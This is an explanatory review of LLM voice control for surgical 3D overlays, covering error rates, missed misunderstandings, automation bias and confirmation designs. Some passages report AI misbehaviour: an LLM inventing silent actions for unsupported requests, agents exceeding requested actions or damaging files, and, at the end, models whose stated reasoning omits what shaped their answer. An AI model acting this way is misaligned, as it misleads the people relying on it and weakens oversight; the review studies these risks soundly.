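The group chose not to compare times or workload because the patients and operations differed too much. That was reasonable with only one operation per interface, but it means the results are mostly the impressions of two people. One of them found the LLM especially useful because the patient had unusual anatomy, with vessels very close to the tumour, and the team had to change the display often. The difference might have seemed smaller in a simpler case. Two of the paper's authors were surgeons at the hospital.

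Javaheri and colleagues observed no technical difficulties with either interface, but misinterpretations could have gone unnoticed, and they report no count of requests or errors. The main complaint about keywords was noise. One surgeon said that when people were talking around the table, you had to say a word "100 times" before the system detected it. An assistant surgeon interviewed for Javaheri's thesis said it took a couple of times.

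The other surgeon pointed out that full sentences also help colleagues who can't see the display. They didn't know what was going on when this surgeon said a single keyword, but they did when the surgeon asked for the vessels near the tumour. This could help to catch errors, because a colleague who knows what the surgeon is looking for might mention a vessel that the surgeon has forgotten. But the request tells colleagues only what the surgeon wants to see, so they would still have to see the overlay to notice that the splenic vein is missing from it.

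Two surgeons wore headsets in each operation, so a second person could in principle have checked the display. In the 20 operations with the keyword version, Javaheri saw the teams informally divide the work. An assistant who kept the headset on often became a navigator, warning the others about hidden structures, while the lead surgeons concentrated on the patient and consulted the overlay when they needed it. A navigator has more time to study the display and may be more likely to spot an omission. But a lead surgeon who relies on the navigator's warnings could be misled by an incomplete display without looking at it.

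### Transparency and later work

Javaheri and colleagues see a drawback to free speech, which is that an LLM can obscure how a request led to an action, while keywords give surgeons a clear sense of cause and effect. They suggest that the system could present its reasoning when it makes a decision or is uncertain, and leave the final judgement to the surgeon. The version they tested could not present its reasoning because the model was prompted to answer without explanation. They also recommend explicit approval before the system acts in riskier uses, and a hybrid of the two interfaces. The published paper is more cautious than the preprint, which lacks the passages on reasoning and approval.

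In her thesis, Javaheri argues that clinicians may feel compelled to follow an overlay that highlights a vessel, even when the system gives no clear justification, and that those with less surgical experience are particularly at risk. An LLM could help by answering questions such as "Why is this region highlighted?", but a fluent explanation can be wrong and make the surgeon rely on the system even more. Javaheri recommends that these systems show their uncertainty and give clinicians access to the underlying data. She did not test these ideas with surgeons.

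The thesis repeats the comparison between keywords and the LLM without adding participants, and no other group appears to have replicated it. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* surveys other LLM assistants, but some do quite different jobs, such as answering questions about surgery or handing over instruments. GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. A new study could measure the miss rate directly by showing surgeons some deliberately wrong displays and counting how many they accept.

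## Do people notice when a machine misunderstands them plausibly?

Nobody appears to have measured how often users of either kind of surgical voice control fail to notice a plausible misunderstanding. The closest evidence comes from people who checked other things, such as train times, dictated notes and diagnoses suggested by a computer.

Like a surgeon using an LLM interface, callers to early spoken timetable systems made a request aloud and the system acted on its own interpretation. *Predicting User Reactions to System Error*, by Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, analysed 152 calls by 39 students and marked each "aware site", the turn in which a caller first realised that the system had misheard. One caller asked for a train from Baltimore to New York on Sunday at 8:30 pm. The system asked for both cities again, so the caller knew at once that it had missed them. The caller found out that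 it had also lost the day and time only when it later offered to look for trains "today at anytime now". The system's questions revealed these errors, but a surgeon would get no such question from an overlay that lacks a vein.

Aware sites exist only for errors that callers discovered, so they don't show how often callers missed one. In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied 20 people using two Dutch timetable systems and found that callers sometimes accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose, but they don't report how often. According to *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, people who discovered an error only when the system's next question was based on it recovered less often, and more slowly, than people whose request the system had rejected.

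### Listening for a wrong word

In the first of four experiments in *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio-Only Interaction* (2018), people listened to a synthetic voice reading a speech recogniser's transcript of their words. They missed more than half of the errors.

*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) reports a similar result with 48 people. Each person recorded 40 short sentences, heard the recogniser's version of each once, and compared it with the original. They correctly judged whether a sentence contained any error 76 to 85% of the time, depending on how the voice read it. But when they had to point to the errors, they found only 49% of the errors. At least 86% of participants rated the task as easy under each style of playback.

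These listeners had nothing else to do, whereas a surgeon is operating. But an overlay stays in view, so the surgeon can look again, while a spoken sentence is over in seconds.

People are much better at noticing errors that make no sense. *Early error detection on word level* describes an experiment in which people worked from very inaccurate recogniser output. They often failed to understand it but seldom misunderstood it, because they could tell which words were unreasonable. An LLM interpreter removes this clue, since a garbled request and a clear one can both produce a tidy image of real vessels.

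This can also happen when the request is clear but the system has no function for it. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) describes a virtual-reality headset that displays social networks and uses an LLM to interpret spoken requests. In a test with typed sentences, the LLM handled all 120 ordinary cases correctly. The developers then tried six requests for analyses that the system could not perform, such as finding a path through the network. The LLM should have asked for clarification each time, but it asked only three times and invented an action for the other three requests. The invented actions ran without an error message, so the result could look correct to the user. Six requests are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and the developers did not measure whether users noticed.

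### Errors that doctors signed

Dictated notes show how well doctors check a machine's version of their own words. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from two US health organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

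| Version of the notes | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | 8,161 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 |

If the doctors added no errors of their own, they left 71% of the errors they received uncorrected. Most of these were trivial, and the doctors may have noticed some and not bothered to fix them. That explanation is less convincing for the clinically significant errors, about half of which remained.

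A doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The recogniser dropped "as needed". The remaining text was still a complete and sensible instruction to take the drug every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor corrected it. This is the closest real counterpart to the missing splenic vein.

The doctors could read at their own pace, but half of them signed more than 23 hours after the text came back, when they may have forgotten their exact words. A surgeon sees the overlay within seconds of asking for it, which should make checking easier.

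### Why a missing vessel is hard to see

A surgeon can see an unwanted artery on the overlay and question it. A missing vein is harder to notice because the surgeon sees only the tissue that would be there anyway, and so has to already expect the vein and look for it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, gives the same reason omissions may be particularly hard to find.

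Nowrin and Vertanen's results seem to contradict this. Their listeners found 62% of the missing words, 49% of the substituted words and only 2% of the added ones. But the listeners had the original sentence in front of them, so they could check off each word as they heard it. An added word had no match in that sentence, and to report it they had to mark the gap between two words. This suggests that people can spot omissions fairly well when they have a complete list of what should be there.

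A surgeon who names four vessels can check the overlay against that list, but one who asks for "the vessels near the tumour" may be relying on the overlay to supply the list. If the overlay then omits a vein, the surgeon who most needs to know about it will find the omission hardest to notice, and could even take it as evidence that no vein is there.

The dictated notes don't show a clear difference in how often doctors corrected omissions and additions. About 76% of the missing words that reached the doctors were still missing after they signed the notes, and about 82% of the added words were still there. Most of these words hardly mattered, so the results provide little evidence of how a surgeon would respond to a missing vessel.

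*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 notes drafted by an LLM, which found six omissions and one fabrication. The fabrication described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the fabrication. The researchers then checked for the omitted items in notes that the doctors had written without the LLM, and the same item was missing from 21 of 36. They concluded that the items were probably not critical to safety. But a doctor who wouldn't have thought to write something down is also unlikely to notice that it's missing from a draft.

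### When the machine gives advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. For example, a surgeon might forget a vein because an overlay omits it, or remove a vessel because the overlay wrongly marks it as invaded by the tumour.

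Wrong advice can affect even experts who are looking at the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

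Like the surgeon, these radiologists were specialists looking at a patient's anatomy, but they were choosing a category on a scale, where a suggestion can easily sway a close decision. Whether the splenic vein is on the overlay is a matter of fact, and a surgeon who thinks to check should seldom get it wrong.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only on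 the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 29 percentage points. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions before they saw an LLM's answer and its sources. The doctors then judged whether the sources supported the LLM's answer and could change their own. In 48 decisions where the doctor was initially right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%). Doctors switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, and in two of the 25 where they saw no support. The sources did not necessarily cause the switch, because doctors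 already inclined to believe the LLM may also have judged its sources more generously.

These doctors had given their own answer first, so they could compare it with the LLM's. A surgeon who asks which vessels the tumour has invaded may have no answer of their own. The surgeon may also not think of the overlay as advice, since it looks the same whether the LLM chose the vessels or the surgeon named them. The 35% figure could be too low for such questions, but it is probably much too high for a plain request to show the portal vein, because the surgeon knows what should appear.

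Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to reverse a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% isn't the rate at which experts failed to notice wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who hadn't. The doctors evidently didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show whether they caught its individual mistakes.

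People may also be no more gullible with machines than with each other. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. The effort of checking advice seems to matter more than its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that automation bias increases as an output becomes harder to verify. Comparing an overlay with the CT scans during an operation is hard, and a surgeon may have to use the same voice interface to bring up the scans.

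### Does reliability make people careless?

Checking takes attention, which a surgeon also needs for the patient. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias and complacency as results of how people divide limited attention. A simple calculation shows why a better machine might receive less of it. Suppose that a check costs c, an uncaught error costs L, and errors occur at rate e. A check that catches every error is worth making if:

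e × L > c

At an error rate of 27%, checking is worthwhile if an uncaught error is at least 3.7 times as bad as having to check. At 6%, the error has to be almost 17 times as bad. A missed vein could be far worse than that, so a surgeon should still check. But people don't know the error rate exactly, and they tend to judge it by the errors they have noticed. An interface whose errors mostly go unnoticed will seem more reliable than it is, and the surgeon may check it less.

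The evidence that people check reliable machines less carefully is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but they had no group that started without them, so the effect of that trust is unknown. In the Pakistani trial, the advice was wrong in half of the cases and still misled trained doctors, which suggests that frequent errors don't make people vigilant if nobody points them out.

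Bao (2023), in *Errors?*, varied the reliability of speech recognition. Eighteen people read phrases aloud and checked the transcripts on a screen, while the software added errors to 0%, 25% or 50% of the transcripts. The recogniser also made errors. People overlooked an error in 5.6%, 6.5% and 8.1% of the submitted phrases, respectively, and Bao concluded that people were less likely to detect errors when the system was less reliable.

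However, those percentages are shares of all phrases, and phrases with errors were more common in the less reliable conditions. Bao also reports how often people accepted the first transcript, which makes it possible to estimate the miss rate. If everyone who re-recorded a phrase did so because of a real error, the figures are:

| Added errors | Phrases re-recorded | Phrases with an overlooked error | Estimated miss rate |
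|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.6% | 5.6% | 19% |
| 25% | 37.7% | 6.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 8.1% | 15% |

On this estimate, people overlooked a slightly larger share of errors when the system was most reliable, the opposite of Bao's conclusion. The difference is small, could be due to chance, and doesn't support a dramatic loss of vigilance, at least over a short session with written text. An operation lasts for hours, though, and a surgeon may use the same system for years.

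### How many misses would cancel the advantage?

In the manikin study, the error rate was 27% with keywords and 6% with the LLM. The LLM interface leaves more errors unnoticed than the keyword interface only if surgeons overlook a large enough share of its mistakes. How large that share must be depends on which errors the two rates include.

If the rates count every error, the break-even point is 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5 times the keyword miss rate, or 22.5% when that rate is 5%, as already calculated.

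But the surgeons themselves declared each task finished, so the published rates may count only the errors they noticed. Call such a rate r. If e is the true error rate and m is the miss rate, r equals e × (1 − m). The true error rate is then r ÷ (1 − m), and the unnoticed errors, e × m, are:

r × m / (1 − m)

If people miss 5% of errors with keywords, the reported error rate of 27% implies about 1.4 unnoticed errors per 100 attempts (27 × 0.05 / 0.95). The LLM's reported error rate, recalculated from the number of attempts, is 6.9%, so it would produce as many unnoticed errors if people missed about 17% of its errors.

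| Miss rate with keywords | LLM break-even if 27% and 6% count all errors | LLM break-even if 27% and 6.9% count only noticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 22.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 45% | 30% |
| 20% | 90% | 49% |

These thresholds are imprecise because the LLM's rate is based on only four failed attempts, and chance could easily have produced one or ten instead. With 5% for keywords and only noticed errors counted, the break-even point would be about 44% with one failure and about 8% with ten.

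Miss rates above 17 or 22% are common in the experiments on listening, dictation and advice, so surgeons could plausibly overlook that share of the LLM's errors. But those experiments mostly measured responses to plausible mistakes, and some of an LLM interpreter's failures are rejections, which are easy to notice and lower the overall miss rate.

If users notice every rejection, they can miss only wrong actions, so tests of other systems give a rough upper limit on the miss rate. Wrong actions made up less than 2% of failures on the worse of the two fixed-command systems that Perrakis and colleagues tested, and at most 23% of VISA's failures. VISA did a different job from the fixed-command systems, and a keyword overlay probably produces more silent errors than a voice-controlled operating table because vessels have similar names. Still, if keyword users miss only 2% of errors, the LLM's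 break-even point falls to 7 to 9%, well within VISA's range.

The calculation assumes that the LLM's miss rate doesn't depend on the rest of the interface, but it might. If attention is limited, an interface that needs fewer attempts and less mental effort leaves surgeons more attention for the overlay. Surgeons in the manikin study reported a lower workload with the LLM, although the overall difference was of borderline significance. *VoiceAlign* (2026) describes software that adapts spoken commands before passing them to an existing voice interface. The software cut failed commands from 26.9% to 13.7%, and users needed a quarter fewer commands to correct a piece of text. People may also tire of repeated failures. Some of Krahmer and colleagues' callers knowingly accepted a wrong result, and a surgeon who has had to say the name of a vein three times might also settle for an incomplete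 overlay.

Assistance can also correct more human mistakes than it causes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the LLM's answers led doctors to correct 110 wrong decisions and change 23 right ones to wrong, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A surgeon who would have forgotten the splenic vein when listing vessels by keyword might see it because the LLM included it. The number of unnoticed errors per 100 requests doesn't measure that benefit. It also doesn't measure where surgeons direct their spare attention, which during an operation may well be to the patient instead of the overlay.

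## Does asking the surgeon to confirm still work?

If surgeons can overlook a missing vein on the overlay, an obvious remedy is to have them confirm the interpreted command before or while it runs. The system can ask for approval, announce what it is doing, or only acknowledge that it has received a request.

| Confirmation | Example | What the surgeon can catch | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
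| Explicit | "Hide the splenic vein, yes or no?" | A wrong command, before it runs | 5 seconds and a spoken answer |
| Implicit | "Hiding the splenic vein" | A wrong command, while it runs or just after | 2 seconds of listening |
| Bare acknowledgement | "OK" | A request that never arrived, if the "OK" doesn't come | Under a second |

The times are estimates that assume an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, plus the 1.5 seconds of silence that Javaheri and colleagues' revised system needed before it sent a request.

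An explicit question can stop a wrong command before it runs, but it also adds a mode in which "yes" is a command. If the system has asked whether to hide a vein on the display, a surgeon who says "yes" to a surgical assistant could approve the command by accident. The recogniser also has to pick out the answer over the same noise that may have garbled the request.

An implicit confirmation treats silence as approval. This is suitable for a display, where a vein that disappears for two seconds does little harm and the surgeon can bring it back, but much less suitable for a robot arm pressing on the patient. If the surgeon misses the announcement because someone was talking, the system still takes the silence as approval.

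The number of errors a confirmation catches is a product:

errors caught = errors made × share the confirmation reveals × share of those the surgeon notices

Asking the surgeon a question instead of making an announcement can raise only the last term, by forcing a response. The middle term depends on what the confirmation contains, and an LLM interpreter affects this term most. Most of the evidence from other fields concerns the last term.

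### What controllers miss

Air traffic control has relied on spoken confirmation for decades. A controller tells a pilot to turn to heading 330, the pilot repeats the instruction (a "readback"), and the controller listens for mistakes. Surgical teams have a similar routine called closed-loop communication, in which a surgeon orders a drug, a colleague repeats the name and dose, and the surgeon confirms them. With a voice-controlled overlay, the machine repeats the surgeon's command and the surgeon listens for mistakes, as the controller does.

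Three analyses of tape recordings, conducted for the FAA, counted how often controllers failed to correct a wrong readback. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered flights between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered takeoffs, landings and taxiing. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control, which handles aircraft arriving at and leaving busy areas.

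| Type of control | Instructions and other substantive messages | Wrong readbacks | Wrong readbacks that controllers missed or left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Tower | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach | 9,409 | About 1% of readbacks | 40% |

The first two percentages are based on a handful of errors, so the difference between them means little. Still, these were professionals whose job includes listening for this kind of mistake. Cardosi and colleagues point out that readback errors are hard to catch, particularly for someone with other duties at the same time. This applies to surgeons, who always have other duties.

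Such miss rates are tolerable in aviation because wrong readbacks are rare. In the en route and tower recordings, controllers missed a wrong readback in fewer than one message in 1,000. An LLM interpreter that makes six errors per 100 requests would leave 2.4 uncorrected if surgeons missed 40% of them, and about 0.7 if they missed 11%. The keyword interface leaves 1.35 per 100 uncorrected, under the earlier assumption that surgeons overlook 5% of its errors. With a spoken readback, the LLM could therefore leave more or fewer uncorrected errors than the keyword interface, depending on how many surgeons miss.

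Pilots made more mistakes reading back longer instructions. In the en route recordings, the share of wrong readbacks rose from 0.7% for instructions with three pieces of information to 1.4% for those with four. Instructions with five or more pieces made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. These errors came mostly from the limits of pilots' memory, which a computer doesn't share, but the surgeon would still have to remember a long list of vessels while comparing it with the request.

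Some pilots answer "roger" instead of reading an instruction back, and all three analyses note that this gives the controller no chance to catch a mistake. The "OK" in Javaheri and colleagues' headset has the same problem because it acknowledges a message without repeating it.

Other pilots repeat only part of the message. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, scored 51 hours of en route recordings much more strictly and counted 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. In most of these the pilot had left something out, and only 4% of responses contained a wrong or transposed value. A partial readback leaves the controller unsure whether the pilot missed the rest or heard it and didn't repeat it. An overlay that sometimes shortens its readbacks would leave the surgeon with the same doubt. If "showing portal vein" can also be short for two veins,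 the surgeon can't tell from it whether one is missing.

Software can now do some of this listening. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts the callsign, command and value from both sides of an exchange and compares them, so that differences in wording don't matter. *SCOPE* (2026) gives an example in which a pilot answered "heading 330" with "30", and a smaller model accepted the readback but an LLM rejected it. A similar monitor could compare a surgeon's request for the portal vein with the resulting function call. But if the surgeon asked for "the vessels near the tumour", the monitor would have no vessel name to check against the call.

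### Approving a machine's proposal

An air traffic controller gives an instruction and listens to the pilot repeat it. Approving an action that a machine proposes in response to an instruction can be harder. Aviation researchers call this management by consent, where the automation works out an action and the pilot must approve it before it takes effect.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested management by consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Their 1999 paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, defines the kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation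 does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in some other undesirable way.

Pilots often approved actions they should have refused, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the system would do.

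An LLM's misinterpretations are implementation conflicts, so the result is discouraging. It may also apply to the missing vein, even though the machine seems to do less than it was asked there, because an extra action can remove something from the display. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example in which a pilot enters a change of runway and the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check only for the change they requested. Similarly, an interpreter might respond to "show the arteries" by also hiding the veins, perhaps to reduce clutter. The surgeon would check for the arteries, find them, and could miss that the veins were gone.

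Telling surgeons to distrust the system may not help much, because being suspicious isn't the same as knowing what to look for. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson's dissertation on this research, found that poor detection was associated with low trust in the automation, among other factors. It was also associated with high trust in air traffic control, which is easier to understand.

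### Clicking and retyping

Hospitals have tested confirmation as a way to stop doctors from ordering a drug or test for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two checks or to none. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one check showed the patient's name, gender and age and required one click to continue. The other blocked the order screen until the clinician typed in the patient's initials, gender and age.

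Across 901,776 ordering sessions, clicking to confirm the patient reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing the patient's initials reduced them by 40%. The click is the usual kind of explicit confirmation, and a person can do it without thinking. To type the initials, the clinician has to establish who the patient is, and can then compare that patient with the intended one. Even with typing, well over half of the errors still got through.

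The trial measured errors indirectly, by counting orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. In follow-up interviews, 170 of 223 such events were found to be real mistakes. But the count missed any wrong order that nobody noticed. The checks clearly prevented mistakes that clinicians would soon have noticed themselves, but concluding that they prevented unnoticed errors equally well requires a further assumption.

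At the operating table, the equivalent of retyping would be to require the surgeon to name the vessels, perhaps in answer to "Which veins do you expect to see?" The surgeon could then check the overlay against that list, but this would add a step and turn free speech back into a keyword interface.

A photograph of the patient in the record requires no response from the clinician. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports a lower rate of wrong-patient orders with photographs, across more than 2.5 million orders. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system, about the same as the reduction from retyping. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. But the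 size of the effect suggests that permanently displaying the relevant fact can prevent some of the errors that a confirmation question would.

### When "yes" becomes automatic

Clinicians in the wrong-patient trial averaged about 224 ordering sessions each over seven months, or roughly one a day. Developers who use AI agents to write software can get hundreds of approval prompts in a day, because the agent needs approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Their experience is the best recent evidence of what happens when people confirm constantly.

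Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

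The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, while a surgeon with a patient on the table has far stronger reasons to pay attention. Even if surgeons caught errors at four times the testers' rate, they would still miss nearly half. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

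People may also become less careful at slower checks, such as code review. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely reason but can't rule out that the AI's code got better.

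People who check one thing carefully don't always check another carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A surgeon could likewise study the overlay carefully and still say "yes" to every question about it.

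Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group approved every action separately. Another set rules in advance, such as "always ask before deleting", and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The group with fewer prompts blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower, and its members had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the lower rate.

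People may also approve actions for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests habit, fatigue and the need to keep the work moving, all of which are common in operating rooms.

In any case, explicit questions take a lot of time for each error they catch. If an LLM interpreter is right 94 times in 100, the correct answer to 94 of every 100 questions is "yes". At five seconds each, 100 questions take more than eight minutes. That is about 83 seconds per error if the surgeon catches all six, which may be worthwhile, but about ten minutes per error if the surgeon catches them at the testers' rate.

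### What should the system read back?

A keyword system can read back the word it recognised, which is as good as reading back the command. With an LLM interpreter, the system can read back the transcript, the function call or the resulting state of the overlay, and these may not match.

The transcript is a poor thing to ask the surgeon to confirm. VISA often produced the right action from a faulty transcript, so asking a surgeon to approve a misheard phrase such as "Age in full" would only have prompted a pointless correction. A similar problem led Javaheri and colleagues to remove their transcript panel. A perfect transcript can also lead to the wrong action, and the surgeon will approve it because the words are correct.

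The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows that repeating an input accurately may do little to catch an error. According to Olson, controllers cleared the crew to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo, and the crew entered "R". The flight computer used "R" for a different beacon, near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn back while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to realise it. A readback of "R" would have matched what they had typed, but they would have found it much harder to approve "Turning left towards Bogotá".

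Reading back the function call gives the surgeon a better idea of what will happen, provided the call is easy to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines reports of coding agents damaging users' files and finds that approval prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A command to restore a saved view has the same problem, because the surgeon would have to remember which vessels were in it, whereas Show(portal vein) names the vessel.

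Something also has to turn the call into a sentence. If the LLM does it, the sentence is another sample from the model. Using r for the readback and the earlier symbols for the surgeon's words (u), the context (c) and the action (a):

r ~ p(r | u, c, a)

The readback depends on both the action and the rest of the model's context, including the surgeon's request, so it may repeat the request even when the action doesn't match. The surgeon then approves the action described in the readback while the software runs a different one. SurgicalRoomAgent has this weakness, and it also starts tasks before the spoken sentence is complete.

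The alternative is a fixed rule, t, that ordinary software applies to the call:

r = t(a)

A fixed rule always turns the command Show(portal vein) into the readback "Showing the portal vein", so the surgeon hears what the software is going to do. The rule would not detect that the surgeon wanted a different vein, so the surgeon still has to judge whether the command is right.

To read back the state, the software checks which structures are visible after the call has run and lists them. This would catch vessels left over from earlier requests. It would also catch a call that failed on its way to the display, a failure of the kind that the valve light at Three Mile Island didn't show. The list could be text in the headset. When Helleberg and Wickens had 15 flight instructors follow air traffic instructions in a simulator, the instructors communicated more accurately with text alone than with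 a synthetic voice or both together. Those instructions were new to the pilots, whereas a surgeon would be checking something already requested, but in both cases text stays visible for a second look.

### Two veins out of three

Suppose the 3D model contains three veins within two centimetres of the tumour: the portal, superior mesenteric and splenic veins. The surgeon says "show the veins near the tumour". The LLM outputs show(portal vein) and show(superior mesenteric vein), but omits the splenic vein.

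| Source of the confirmation | What the surgeon hears or reads | Does it expose the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare acknowledgement | "OK" | No |
| Transcript | "Show the veins near the tumour" | No, since the transcript is correct |
| LLM's paraphrase, vague | "Showing the veins near the tumour" | No, and it implies that the set is complete |
| LLM's paraphrase, mismatched | "Showing the portal, superior mesenteric and splenic veins" | No, and it names a vein that isn't there |
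| Fixed rule applied to the call | "Showing the portal vein and superior mesenteric vein" | Only to a surgeon who expects the splenic vein |
| Visible state | "Visible: tumour, portal vein, superior mesenteric vein" | Only to a surgeon who expects the splenic vein |
| State compared with a measurement | "Showing two of three veins within 2 cm. Splenic vein hidden." | Yes |

Adding "yes or no?" to any of these affects when the surgeon can object, but it gives the surgeon no new information about what might be wrong. Even an attentive surgeon is likely to answer "yes" to "Show the veins near the tumour, yes or no?"

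The fixed rule and the visible state are still an improvement over the overlay alone. They turn a picture with a gap into a short list of names, which a surgeon who knows the anatomy can check quickly. They help least when the surgeon is asking to find out which veins are close.

The last confirmation works for that surgeon too, because it names what is absent. It would also reveal a splenic vein that was missing because of an instruction the surgeon gave ten minutes earlier and forgot. But the software has to use the 3D model, not the LLM, to find the veins within two centimetres, and it needs its own definition of "near". The surgeon may have meant three centimetres, but can correct the distance if the readback states it. For "Can you show me what should be resected?", no simple measurement can produce a list for comparison. The distances also go out of date once the surgeon has moved the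 pancreas.

### Letting the model explain itself

If the system presented its reasoning, as Javaheri and colleagues suggest, the surgeon would have more to check than with a readback. For the missing vein, the system might output: "The portal and superior mesenteric veins touch the tumour. The splenic vein is 14 mm away, so I left it out." The surgeon could then see that the vein was left out because the model interpreted "near" narrowly, and could correct that in a few words.

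The explanation is useful only if it is true, and a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These percentages won't apply directly to surgical voice control, because both models are old and a request to display a vein is different from a test question.

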